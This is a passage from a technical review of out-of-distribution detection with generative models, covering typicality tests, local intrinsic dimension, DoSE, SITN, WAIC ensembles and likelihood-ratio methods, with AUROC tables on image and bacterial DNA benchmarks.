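The threshold should therefore come from batches of real held-out data, as in step 2 above, and these should resemble the batches the system will receive. Resampling mixes images from the whole dataset, but consecutive images from a factory camera may all show one kind of part. The average likelihood of such batches varies more than that of resampled batches, so a threshold set on resampled batches would raise too many false alarms.

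A batch test also gives only one answer for the whole batch. If one image in a batch of 25 is an outlier, it moves the average by only a twenty-fifth of its deviation. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* gives this as its main practical objection to the typicality test and aims for a rule that works on single inputs.

### Typicality or estimation error

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath reject the typical-set explanation and attribute the failures to estimation error. In their view, a model assigns high likelihood to house numbers because it has estimated the density incorrectly.

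The best score from the previous section is the ratio of outlier density to training density. At the origin of the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian, the training density is $e^{1536}$ times its typical value, so flagging an input there makes sense only if the outlier density is higher by an even larger factor. This can happen if, for example, a broken camera returns the same grey image every time. But the builder has to have some such outlier in mind, because being far from the typical set does not by itself make an input more likely to come from another source.

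If typicality explains the failure, even a perfect model would give some outliers high likelihoods, so the builder should keep the model and change the decision rule. If estimation error explains it, a two-sided rule works only where the model's errors happen to push the outliers' likelihoods outside the normal range, so the builder has to repeat the tests after every retraining. Improving the model's average fit does not guarantee a lasting repair, which needs a different architecture or information about the outliers.

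Some of Nalisnick and colleagues' results favour estimation error as the explanation. With models trained on FashionMNIST, the typicality test flagged 99% of two-image NotMNIST batches using a VAE but only 1% using a PixelCNN, which did no better with batches of 25. If both models had learned the true density accurately, their results should have been similar, though the VAE only bounds the likelihood.

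The Gaussian picture also does not apply literally to Glow. Moving a flow's code from the typical distance to the origin raises the likelihood by at most 0.72 bits per dimension. The gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 was 1.075 bits per dimension, and the excess appeared in the volume term. A test of whether codes lie at the typical distance caught only 35% of SVHN batches, even with 25 images per batch.

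### High density with almost no probability

A model's density estimates can be badly wrong in a region where the model almost never generates samples. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) build a detector on this observation, which they credit to Zhang and colleagues. They explain the observation using the number of directions in which the data can vary.

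Suppose a model in three dimensions is a mixture of two distant Gaussians. The first holds 99% of the probability and is shaped like a flat disc, with a standard deviation of 1 in two directions and 0.001 in the third. The second holds 1% and is shaped like a needle, with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.001 in the other two. The density at the centre of the needle is about ten times that at the centre of the disc, because the needle has about a hundredth of the disc's probability in a thousandth of its volume.

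This effect can be enormous in images. If the second component is ten times narrower than the first in each of 100 directions, its density gains a factor of $10^{100}$. It could hold only $10^{-50}$ of the probability and still have a density $10^{50}$ times higher than the first component's. No one would ever see a sample from it, and training would hardly penalise the mistake. Both examples are worked out from the mixture.

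The local intrinsic dimension at a point is the number of directions in which one can move from it while staying on the surface where the model concentrates its probability. For points on a circle drawn in a plane, it is 1. Kamkari and colleagues argue that simple images such as house numbers lie on surfaces of lower dimension than the training images, so a model can give them high density but negligible total probability. This also explains why the failure is asymmetric. If the outliers varied in more directions than the training data, high density over all of them would add up to a large probability, and the model would generate them.

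Their detector accepts an input only if both its likelihood and its local dimension are high. A low likelihood is suspicious for the usual reason, and a high likelihood with a low local dimension suggests a narrow spike of density. The dimension can come from the trained model itself. A diffusion model, for example, estimates the score, which is the direction in which the log-density increases fastest. Slightly off the surface, the score points straight back towards it. One adds a little noise to the input many times, collects the score vectors as the columns of a matrix $S(x)$ and counts the independent directions among them:

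$$\mathrm{LID}(x) \approx d - \mathrm{rank}\,S(x)$$

Here $d$ is the number of input values. Around the circle, the scores at a given point all lie along the radius, so the rank is 1 and the estimate is $2-1=1$.

Kamkari and colleagues report that the detector matches or beats the best previous results with the same kinds of model. It is worth checking whether false alarms are concentrated on plain images within the training data, such as an aircraft against a clear sky, because these probably also have a high likelihood and a low local dimension.

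### Several statistics at once

Density of states estimation (DoSE) checks whether several measurements of an input are typical of the training data, instead of checking only its likelihood. The name comes from statistical physics, where the density of states counts how many configurations of a system have a given value, such as an energy. For a flow, DoSE uses three statistics: the log-likelihood, the log-probability of the code and the volume term. The builder computes them for the training images and estimates how common each value is, usually with a kernel density estimate, which adds up small bumps centered on the observed values. A new input's score is the sum of its three log-densities, and the detector flags inputs with low scores.

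*Density of States Estimation* derives a bound that shows why single inputs are harder than batches. With $p^*$ the true distribution, $p$ the model and $s$ the number of inputs in a batch, it reads

$$\epsilon^2 \, P(\text{batch outside the typical set}) \le \mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)^2 + \frac{1}{s}\mathrm{Var}_{p^*}[\log p(x)]$$

Here an in-distribution batch is outside the typical set if its average negative log-likelihood under the model differs from the true entropy by more than $\epsilon$. Maximum-likelihood training reduces the first term on the right, and larger batches reduce the second. With a single input, there is no averaging to reduce the variance, and ordinary training does not aim to reduce it. A better statistic would keep both terms small. In practice, the bound can't be used to choose that statistic, because it depends on the unknown true entropy and several candidates scored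 about the same under an estimate of it. DoSE therefore combines several statistics.

Adding the log-densities treats the statistics as independent. A flow's statistics are dependent, because the log-likelihood is the sum of the other two, so adding them counts some evidence more than once. This affects which inputs rank highest, but the builder can still get the intended false-alarm rate by setting the threshold on held-out images. A one-class support vector machine does not assume independence, because it learns a boundary around the training values of all the statistics jointly.

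DoSE still uses a density threshold, but in the space of the chosen statistics instead of pixels. This amounts, by the argument of the previous section, to assuming that outliers are spread evenly over the values of those statistics. That is more useful than assuming that outliers look like static, but it does not help detect outliers whose likelihood, code probability and volume term are all ordinary.

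### Testing the noise behind an image

The code a flow assigns to an image contains far more information than the probability it assigns. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) uses this in a detector called SITN, which runs a flow matching model backwards, from an image to the noise it would have started from. If the model is accurate, the 3,072 noise values for an in-distribution image should behave like independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so a single image provides a sample large enough for ordinary statistical tests.

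The first test checks whether the values follow the normal distribution. Let $\hat F(z)$ be the share of the image's $D$ noise values that lie below $z$, and $\Phi(z)$ the probability that a standard normal value does. SITN computes the Anderson–Darling statistic, which adds up the squared gaps between the two and gives extra weight to the tails:

$$S_{AD} = D\int \frac{\left(\hat F(z)-\Phi(z)\right)^2}{\Phi(z)\left(1-\Phi(z)\right)}\,d\Phi(z)$$

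The first test's statistic rises when the distribution of noise values has the wrong mean, spread or shape. The second test checks for dependence between the values. It splits the noise into spatial frequencies and divides the standard deviation of their power by the mean power. The result, $S_{CV}$, is about 1 for pure noise and higher when patterns concentrate the power in a few frequencies.

Each test can detect problems that don't show up in the probability of the code. If every value in the noise were 1, its squared length would be 3,072, in the middle of the typical set, but the values would not be normally distributed. Sorting Gaussian noise into ascending order leaves its probability and $S_{AD}$ unchanged, but makes neighbouring values almost equal, which raises $S_{CV}$.

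SITN combines the statistics by converting each into the share of held-out in-distribution images with an equal or lower value, then taking the larger share. An image above 70% of them on the first statistic and 99% on the second scores 0.99. Taking the larger share makes high scores more common, so the alarm threshold must be calibrated on a separate set of in-distribution images.

Bomatter and colleagues trained one model each on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA and computed every score from those models. They shrank CelebA's portraits to 32 by 32 pixels instead of enlarging the smaller images, because enlarging blurs them and a detector can then succeed by picking up the blur. An earlier diffusion-based detector had scored 0.999 on CIFAR-10 against CelebA with enlarged images but 0.502 with shrunken ones. They also tested the CIFAR-10 model on 19 kinds of artificial corruption like fog, motion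 blur and compression. The table reports AUROCs.

| Training data | Out-distribution | Raw likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
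| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 (average) | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

SITN had the highest score in every row but one, where all four methods were nearly perfect. It also beat an ensemble score and a correction for image complexity on all six pairs of datasets. The hardest pair was CIFAR-10 against CelebA. Given one image from each, even SITN would misrank them about a third of the time, and typicality and DoSE did worse than guessing. CIFAR-10's likelihoods spread widely, and those of CelebA's portraits cluster near the middle of that range, so the portraits look more typical than many CIFAR-10 images.

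The averages over corruptions hide large differences. For compressed images, SITN scored 0.97 and DoSE 0.65. For reduced contrast, SITN scored 0.60, compared with 0.70 for DoSE and 0.69 for typicality. Raw likelihood detected added Gaussian noise perfectly, while SITN scored 0.91, so a builder who mainly expects a noisy sensor has no reason to replace the likelihood.

SITN also has trouble with constant backgrounds because the model does not turn large uniform patches into proper Gaussian noise, even for CIFAR-10 images. The patches remain visible in the noise, so the normality test flags ordinary images that resemble the training data. Bomatter and colleagues suspect the network architecture is the cause. A builder whose images often have plain backgrounds should inspect the noise before relying on this statistic. Typicality and DoSE have a similar problem, as many of the images they rated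 most suspicious were simple CIFAR-10 images.

These results come from the method's developers, who also implemented the competing methods themselves. The confidence intervals are narrow, at most about 0.007 either side for SITN, but they come from resampling the test images and do not cover differences between training runs. The noise statistics themselves seem to account for most of the improvement on SVHN, since the AUROC was still 0.915 when Bomatter and colleagues combined them by DoSE's method instead of taking the larger share. The comparison omits local intrinsic dimension, which Bomatter and colleagues consider too computationally demanding for these models because it requires the full matrix of derivatives of the flow, about 9.4 million entries for a CIFAR-10 image.

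Unfamiliar inputs are sometimes harder to detect from the noise. In *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to find mispronounced sounds in recordings of children by running a text-to-speech flow backwards. Using the probability of the resulting noise to separate correct from incorrect sounds gave an AUROC of only 0.545, and using the noise's closeness to the typical distance gave 0.578. The likelihood, which also includes the volume term, gave 0.641. Neither noise score measures normality or dependence the way SITN does, so SITN might do better.

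A mispronounced vowel is harder to detect than a house number among animals and vehicles, because it is still recognisably speech and affects only a short stretch of the recording. Cao and colleagues had more success measuring how straight the path was between the recording and the noise. This measure, taken relative to the same measure under different conditions, reached 0.738, compared with 0.915 for a detector based on speech recognition.

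## Ensembles of generative models

Training the same generative model several times from different random starting parameters produces an ensemble. Its members fit the training data about equally well but may score unfamiliar inputs differently. Builders can average the members' likelihoods, hoping that individual errors cancel, or treat disagreement among the members as a sign that an input is unfamiliar.

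Suppose five models assign an image log-likelihoods of −7,000, −7,010, −6,990, −7,005 and −6,995 nats. Averaging the likelihoods gives the image a score slightly above the mean log-likelihood of −7,000, while penalising disagreement between the models gives it one below that mean.

### Averaging the likelihoods

Nalisnick and colleagues tried averaging when they first reported that likelihoods fail on house numbers. Ensembles of classifiers were known to be less overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, and averaging over models is also a crude form of Bayesian inference, which averages over all parameter values that the training data leave plausible. They trained five Glow models on CIFAR-10 and scored each image by

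$$p(x) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5} p(x;\theta_m)$$

SVHN still received higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 training images, by almost the same margin as with one model.

Arithmetic partly explains this. Averaging likelihoods is almost the same as taking the highest one, so a single model that assigns too high a likelihood to an outlier is enough to spoil the result. In the example, the largest likelihood, $e^{-6990}$, is about 150 times the next largest, so the average is roughly a fifth of it and has a logarithm of −6,991.6. With five models, the logarithm of the average is at most about 1.6 nats below the highest log-likelihood, whereas the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 is about 2,290 nats per image (converted from the 1.075 bits per dimension reported for Glow).

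Averaging the log-likelihoods instead gives every member equal influence, but it only removes errors that differ between members. Write the log-likelihood from model $m$ as

$$\log p(x;\theta_m) = \ell(x) + b(x) + e_m(x)$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the correct value, $b(x)$ is an error that all members share and $e_m(x)$ is an error that depends on the random start. Adding models shrinks the average of the $e_m$ towards zero and leaves $b$ as it was. The variance across members does not reveal $b$ either, because it is the same for all of them.

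The members of an ensemble probably share most of their error on SVHN. The variance argument predicts that a constant-volume Glow will assign SVHN a higher likelihood than its training data whatever its weights, so retraining cannot reverse the order. Nalisnick and colleagues cite their ensemble as support for this, but its members were ordinary Glows, which the argument's formula does not cover.

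Mixing architectures may not help much, because quite different models make similar errors. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) reports an AUROC of 0.113 for a PixelCNN on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) reports 0.091 for a related model, PixelCNN++, on FashionMNIST against MNIST.

### Penalising disagreement

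Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, proposed subtracting the variance of the log-likelihoods from their mean:

$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p(x;\theta)] - \mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p(x;\theta)]$$

A low score suggests that the input is out-of-distribution. The five log-likelihoods in the example have a mean of −7,000 and a population variance of 50, so the score is −7,050.

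WAIC stands for Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, a statistic that estimates how well a model will predict new data by correcting its fit to the training data. The correction assumes that the parameters are random draws from their Bayesian posterior distribution. Choi and colleagues used five independently trained models in place of these draws. They reasoned that the training data determine the likelihoods of familiar inputs but leave those of unfamiliar inputs to chance, so the models should disagree more about outliers. Nalisnick and colleagues object in their paper on typicality that no rigorous argument shows why WAIC should measure how well an input fits a model.

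The original results were impressive. The table gives AUROCs, which for the VAE are computed from a bound on the likelihood rather than its exact value. Omniglot consists of handwritten characters from many alphabets.

| Model and training data | Out-distribution | One model's likelihood | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.075 | 1.000 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.756 | 0.997 |
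| Glow, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 0.938 | 0.956 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 upside down | 0.506 | 0.504 |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.423 | 0.766 |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | Omniglot | 0.568 | 0.796 |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | Adversarial images | 0.001 | 1.000 |

The adversarial images had been altered to raise their likelihood. An ensemble should be good at detecting attacks that exploit one model's peculiarities, though an attacker who knows about the ensemble could target all its members at once.

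Ensembles did not always help much. WAIC was no better than guessing on upside-down photographs. On credit-card fraud, a single VAE had an AUROC of 0.946 and the ensemble had 0.947. The first FashionMNIST ensemble did poorly on every out-of-distribution dataset until Choi and colleagues reduced the weight of one term in the VAE's training objective. Someone building a detector without examples of outliers would not have known that this change was needed.

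### Why the result was a surprise

Choi and colleagues argued that WAIC should not have worked on SVHN. They fitted an ensemble of Gaussians to samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian, leaving out a different sample each time. WAIC fell steadily with distance from the centre, just as the likelihood does, so the centre scored best even though samples almost never fall there.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose each model estimates only the mean of a standard Gaussian, with an error of variance $s^2$ in every coordinate. The average log-likelihood at $x$ is then a constant minus $\tfrac12\|x\|^2$, and the variance across models is another constant plus $s^2\|x\|^2$. Combining them gives

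$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x) = \text{constant} - \left(\tfrac12 + s^2\right)\|x\|^2$$

The models agree most at the centre, so the penalty further favours images whose codes lie near it. In Choi and colleagues' Glow models, the codes of SVHN images lay closer to the centre than those of CIFAR-10 images. By this reasoning, WAIC should have accepted the SVHN images as in-distribution.

They attribute this to differences between the Glow models on SVHN that the fitted Gaussians do not show. The distance of the codes from the centre varied more between models for SVHN and CelebA than for CIFAR-10. They suggest that SVHN images are so unlike the training images that their likelihoods depend heavily on the starting parameters and other details of training. This is plausible, but it means that the detector's success depends on how much the models vary on a particular out-distribution, which ordinary training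 does not control.

*Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which Alemi also co-authored, is more cautious about WAIC, warning that the method does not address the underlying problem with high-dimensional likelihoods and may be unreliable in broader applications.

### How the units change the score

WAIC subtracts the variance of the log-likelihoods from their mean. The variance is in squared units and the mean is not, so WAIC's rankings depend on the units. If we divide each log-likelihood in the example by 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, the mean becomes −2.279 and the variance about 0.000005. The variance penalty shrinks from 0.7% of the mean's size to about two millionths of it, so the score is practically the mean log-likelihood and has the same faults.

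Even switching from nats to bits can reverse a ranking. Let image A be the one in the example, and let image B have a mean of −7,050 nats and a variance of 10.

| Units | WAIC of A | WAIC of B | More suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nats per image | −7,050 | −7,060 | B |
| Bits per image | −10,203 | −10,192 | A |
| Nats per dimension | −2.27865 | −2.29492 | B |

The theory behind WAIC uses natural logarithms of the whole likelihood, so nats per image is the obvious unit. The builder should choose a unit before looking at any results and report it with them. The divisor in the variance also matters, since dividing by four instead of five raises the example's variance from 50 to 62.5.

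Published definitions of WAIC also vary. *Do Bayesian Variational Autoencoders Know What They Don't Know?* (2022) writes the formula with likelihoods instead of log-likelihoods. Taken literally, that formula would be useless for the example, because $e^{-7000}$ rounds to zero in ordinary computer arithmetic. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) uses five Glows, one of them trained on deliberately corrupted images. Two results for "five-model WAIC" may therefore not be comparable.

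When likelihoods are measured in nats per image, a small disagreement between the models has a large effect on WAIC. To cancel SVHN's 2,290-nat advantage, the variance for SVHN must exceed the variance for CIFAR-10 by 2,290. If the models agreed perfectly on CIFAR-10, a standard deviation of 48 nats on SVHN, or only 0.022 bits per dimension, would be enough. Differences in training too small to affect sample quality could therefore determine whether WAIC works.

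### Attempts to reproduce it

Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the SVHN result with five Glow models of their own. The WAIC scores of SVHN images overlapped with or exceeded those of CIFAR-10 images, and neither a different optimiser nor early stopping changed this.

Bomatter and colleagues included WAIC in their 2026 comparison of detectors, using five flow matching models for each training set. Its AUROCs were far from those originally reported.

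| Training data | Out-distribution | One model's likelihood | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.332 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.450 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.745 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.736 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.609 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.449 |

WAIC still ranked CIFAR-10 and SVHN backwards, and it made the detectors that had worked much worse. In every row but the second, it moved the AUROC towards 0.5. One would expect this if the variance were mostly noise, unrelated to whether an image was familiar.

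Bomatter and colleagues looked into the poor results by plotting the mean and variance of the log-likelihoods for the CIFAR-10 ensemble. The variances for CIFAR-10 and SVHN overlapped heavily, so the penalty did not separate them. They suggest that flow matching produces more stable likelihoods than Glow.

*Exploring and Exploiting Stability in Latent Flow Matching* (2026) provides some related evidence for stability. It reports that removing much of the training data hardly changes the paths from noise to images, at least when a formula computes the flow directly from the data. But similar paths do not guarantee similar likelihoods, which also depend on how the velocity field changes around each path.

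Stability also cannot be the whole explanation. If the five models had agreed almost exactly, the penalty would have been negligible and WAIC would have scored about the same as the raw likelihood. Instead, the AUROC on SVHN against CIFAR-10 fell from 0.980 to 0.745. Evidently, the models disagreed enough to reorder the images, but no more about unfamiliar images than about familiar ones. The failed replication used Glow, so WAIC can fail without flow matching.

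The original experiment and the 2026 test differ in several other ways. Choi and colleagues trained Glow for 200,000 steps with a public library's default settings, and Glow computes its likelihood in a single pass. Bomatter and colleagues trained for 500,000 steps, kept the version with the lowest validation loss and computed likelihoods by numerical integration. They also held out a tenth of the training images, while Choi and colleagues trained on the full set. Even the raw likelihoods gave different AUROCs on CelebA, 0.756 in the original and 0.496 in the later test, so the models or the image processing must have differed in a way that affected the results. On SVHN, the AUROCs for the raw likelihoods were close, which makes the difference in WAIC more striking.

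The original figures still appear in later work. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* lists AUROCs of 0.766, 0.796 and 1.000 for WAIC, identical to the original results. A builder who finds a perfect score in several comparison tables should check whether anyone retrained the models. Two independent attempts have failed to reproduce the SVHN result, so WAIC is not a safe default.

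### Other ways to measure disagreement

Instead of combining the mean and the variance in a fixed proportion, a builder can rank images by the standard deviation of their log-likelihoods, as in *Do Bayesian Variational Autoencoders Know What They Don't Know?*. This ranking is the same whatever units the log-likelihoods are in. The builder could also use the mean and the variance as two separate statistics in DoSE. Neither change helps if the variance contains no information about the outliers.

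Models in an ensemble can also disagree in what they generate. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) trains three conditional flow matching models and measures how far apart their outputs are for the same condition. The spread is low for valid conditions and rises for conditions unlike those in training. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares the models' velocity fields instead and uses the result to flag likely robot failures. Both methods test whether the models have learned how to respond to a condition, such as an instruction to a robot. An unconditional image model has no such condition, so these results do not show that its likelihoods would be any more useful.

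### Costs and checks

Each flow matching model in the 2026 test took about 20 hours to train on one graphics processor, and computing likelihoods took about six minutes per 1,000 images. The four extra models for each of the three training sets added about 400 hours to an experiment that had needed about 100. At that speed, five models would take about 1.8 seconds per image, which is too slow for a factory camera that photographs a part every second unless the models run in parallel. Glow takes less computation to evaluate, but the builder still has to train, store and update five models.

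Five models also give a poor estimate of the variance. If log-likelihoods are normally distributed across training runs, the central 95% range for the sample variance of five of them runs from about an eighth of the true value to nearly three times it. *Resultant* (2024) argues that WAIC reliably improves on a single model's likelihood only with a very large ensemble, which is impractical for most builders.

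Before training more models, a builder can score the same images twice with one model to see how much the scores vary by chance. Some implementations add random noise to the pixels or estimate the volume term from random samples, and the resulting variation would look like disagreement between models. Using the same random numbers for every member removes some of this variation, and averaging repeated scores reduces the rest.

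After training a small ensemble, the builder should compare its variance on held-out familiar images with its variance on whatever unfamiliar images are available, including simulated faults. If the two sets of variances overlap as heavily as they did for Bomatter and colleagues, changing the weight of the penalty will not help much. The builder should also report the AUROC of the mean alone, the variance alone and WAIC, because a good WAIC score may come entirely from the mean. These tests should include cases where a single model already works, since WAIC worsened detection most in those cases in 2026.

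The builder can leave out each of the five models in turn and recompute the scores. If the AUROC changes a lot when one model is missing, the result probably depends on that training run and may not hold after the next retraining. Either way, the alarm threshold needs recalibrating after every retraining, because the variance on familiar images can change even when the average fit does not.

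## Likelihood ratios and complexity corrections

Averaging an ensemble helps so little on house numbers probably because its members share most of their error. Subtracting one model's log-likelihood from another's can remove a shared error. If both models overrate an image by 2,000 nats, that error cancels. But the two models must differ in how well they describe the training source, or the result will be mostly noise.

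The second model is usually a background model, which describes features that many data sources have in common. With parameters $\theta$ for the main model and $\theta_0$ for the background model, the score is

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log p(x;\theta) - \log p(x;\theta_0)$$

and a low score suggests that the input is out-of-distribution. The background density stands in for the unknown outlier density in the best possible ratio, so choosing a background model amounts to guessing what the outliers look like.

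### Known and new bacteria

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) developed this approach in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* for a medical problem. Laboratories can identify bacteria from short pieces of DNA, for example to diagnose sepsis, but a classifier will give a familiar label to a bacterium that was undiscovered when the classifier was trained. The paper cites estimates that 60% to 80% of genomic sequences come from unknown bacteria.

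Their benchmark copies this situation by grouping bacteria according to discovery date. The training data contain ten genera known before 2011, such as *Salmonella* and *Staphylococcus*. Sixty genera discovered from 2011 to 2015 serve as outliers for tuning, and sixty discovered later are used for the final test. Every input is a sequence of 250 letters, each A, C, G or T.

The main model was a recurrent network that predicts each DNA letter from the ones before it. Its likelihood separated known from new bacteria with an AUROC of only 0.626. Ren and colleagues found that the likelihood depended heavily on GC-content, the share of letters that are G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria. A new bacterium could therefore get a high likelihood just by having the right GC-content.

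To remove this effect, they treat each input as a background part $x_B$ and a meaningful part $x_S$, and assume that the two are independent. The score becomes

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log\frac{p(x_B;\theta)\,p(x_S;\theta)}{p(x_B;\theta_0)\,p(x_S;\theta_0)}$$

If both models describe the background equally well, the $x_B$ terms cancel and only the meaningful part counts. Nobody has to mark which letters belong to which part. The background model comes from damaged training data:

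1. Choose an alteration rate $\mu$.
2. Go through every training sequence, select each position with probability $\mu$ and put a random letter there.
3. Train a second model with the same architecture on the altered sequences. An optional penalty on large weights, with strength $\lambda$, further discourages it from learning detailed patterns.
4. Score new inputs by the difference between the two log-likelihoods.

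Random alterations destroy long patterns much faster than they change the overall proportions of letters. At a rate of 0.2, with replacements drawn from all four letters, a ten-letter pattern stays intact about 20% of the time, while a GC content of 70% falls only to 66% (both calculated). Copying a published rate without checking its definition can produce the wrong amount of alteration. In the paper's text, a selected letter is replaced with one of the other three, but in its pseudocode the replacement is drawn from all four, which leaves a quarter of the selected letters unchanged.

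The following example uses invented log-probabilities, in nats, for two six-letter sequences. The main model has learned that the known bacterium often contains the pattern ATTA. The background model has learned only that G and C are more common than A and T.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known bacterium | G | A | T | T | A | C | |
| Main model | −1.1 | −1.7 | −1.2 | −0.9 | −1.1 | −1.0 | −7.0 |
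| Background model | −1.1 | −1.8 | −1.8 | −1.8 | −1.8 | −1.1 | −9.4 |
| Difference | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| New bacterium | G | C | G | C | C | G | |
| Main model | −1.0 | −1.1 | −1.0 | −1.1 | −1.2 | −1.0 | −6.4 |
| Background model | −1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 | −6.6 |
| Difference | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The main model alone gives the new bacterium a higher log-likelihood than the known one (−6.4 versus −7.0) because the new bacterium's letters are common ones. The difference between the two models' log-likelihoods reverses the order, and nearly all of the known bacterium's 2.4 nats come from the pattern.

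The example also shows why the alteration rate matters. At a rate near zero, the two models are almost the same, so every difference is close to zero. At a rate of one, the background model gives each letter a probability of one quarter, so six letters have a log-likelihood of −8.3 nats. The differences are then 1.3 for the known bacterium and 1.9 for the new one, which is the wrong order again.

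Even a good rate only partly removes the background, because the alterations also change the background a little. Suppose the main model learns only a GC-content of 70%, and the background model only a GC-content of 66%. Ten percentage points of extra GC-content in a 250-letter sequence then raise the main model's log-likelihood by about 21 nats and the log-likelihood ratio by about 4.6. In the real experiment, Ren and colleagues found the ratio was roughly independent of GC-content.

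### Choosing the alteration rate

On the test bacteria, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.732 when Ren and colleagues tuned only the alteration rate, and to 0.755 when they also tuned the weight penalty. The best competing method, an adapted version of ODIN (a detector based on a classifier's confidence), reached 0.697, and an ensemble of 20 classifiers reached 0.695. At a true-positive rate of 80%, the false-positive rate fell from 66% to 47%, a clear improvement but still far from dependable for diagnosis.

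They trained neither model on outliers, but they did use outliers for tuning, from the sixty genera discovered from 2011 to 2015. Without the weight penalty, the AUROC on these genera was 0.551 at a rate of 0.01, 0.664 at 0.05, 0.719 at 0.1 and 0.763 at 0.2. The best rate was the highest they tried, so a higher one might have worked better. The choice of rate mattered much less with a moderate penalty of $\lambda = 10^{-4}$, which kept the AUROC between 0.764 and 0.775 at all four rates.

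A builder with no outliers can simulate them by altering held-out training inputs. For DNA, Ren and colleagues changed letters at a rate of 10%, because bacteria in the same family share about 90% of their sequence. Tuning on these simulated outliers selected the same settings as tuning on real ones.

Tuning on simulated outliers looks less reliable in the image experiments. With FashionMNIST as training data, the ratio raised the AUROC on MNIST from 0.089 to 0.994 after tuning on the letters of NotMNIST. But in the one tuning run the paper tabulates, the best of nine settings scored only 0.798 on NotMNIST, and six of the nine ranked letters as more familiar than clothing. Tuning on simulated outliers (clothing images with 2% of their pixels altered) selected a setting that scored 0.958 on MNIST but 0.414 on NotMNIST. Ren and colleagues conclude that the settings are easy to tune, which seems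 true for MNIST but not for images in general.

The result can also vary between training runs. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the average AUROC rose from 0.095 to 0.931, with a reported standard error of 0.032 over ten runs. That implies a standard deviation of about 0.1 between runs, so a builder who trains each model once could get a considerably worse detector.

The likelihood ratio is weakest on close relatives of the bacteria in the training data. For *Lelliottia*, one of the closest test genera, it scored 0.535, while the classifier ensemble scored 0.866. For *Dietzia*, the ratio scored 0.796 and the ensemble 0.306. Since the two methods fail on different bacteria, a laboratory might benefit from running both.

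Seldon's *Source code for alibi_detect.od.llr* is a public implementation of the method and uses a PixelCNN unless the user supplies another model.

### A broad collection of images

Noise is a crude way to obtain general features. In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) instead train the background model on a broad collection of real images. They reason that convolutional networks learn much the same local features, such as smooth patches, from any set of natural images, and that these features dominate the likelihood.

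They found strong evidence for this. Glow models trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and the large, varied 80 Million Tiny Images ranked images in almost the same order, with rank correlations above 0.96 for every pair of models. In another test, they combined the Fourier amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. The mixtures looked like the image that supplied the phases. Their likelihoods, however, had a correlation above 0.8 with those of the amplitude image and below 0.05 with those of the phase image, so an image's content had little effect on its likelihood.

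Schirrmeister and colleagues fine-tuned a Tiny Images model separately on each narrower training set. They then subtracted the log-likelihood of a general model (the background) from that of the fine-tuned model. The table gives AUROCs for Glow with three choices of background, one of which is the image compressor PNG.

| Training data | Out-distribution | Raw likelihood | PNG | Glow on Tiny Images | PixelCNN++ on Tiny Images |
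|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.088 | 0.754 | 0.939 | 0.166 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.668 | 0.534 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.492 | 0.441 | 0.528 | 0.542 |
| Average of nine pairs | | 0.613 | 0.730 | 0.857 | 0.532 |

Of the three backgrounds, only the matching one did at least as well as the raw likelihood on all nine pairs. The last column shows how much the architecture matters. PixelCNN++ compresses CIFAR images far better than Glow, but its advantage on SVHN is smaller. Subtracting its log-likelihood from Glow's therefore penalises the CIFAR images most, even though both models were trained on suitable data. When PixelCNN++ was also the main model, the same background scored 0.944 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

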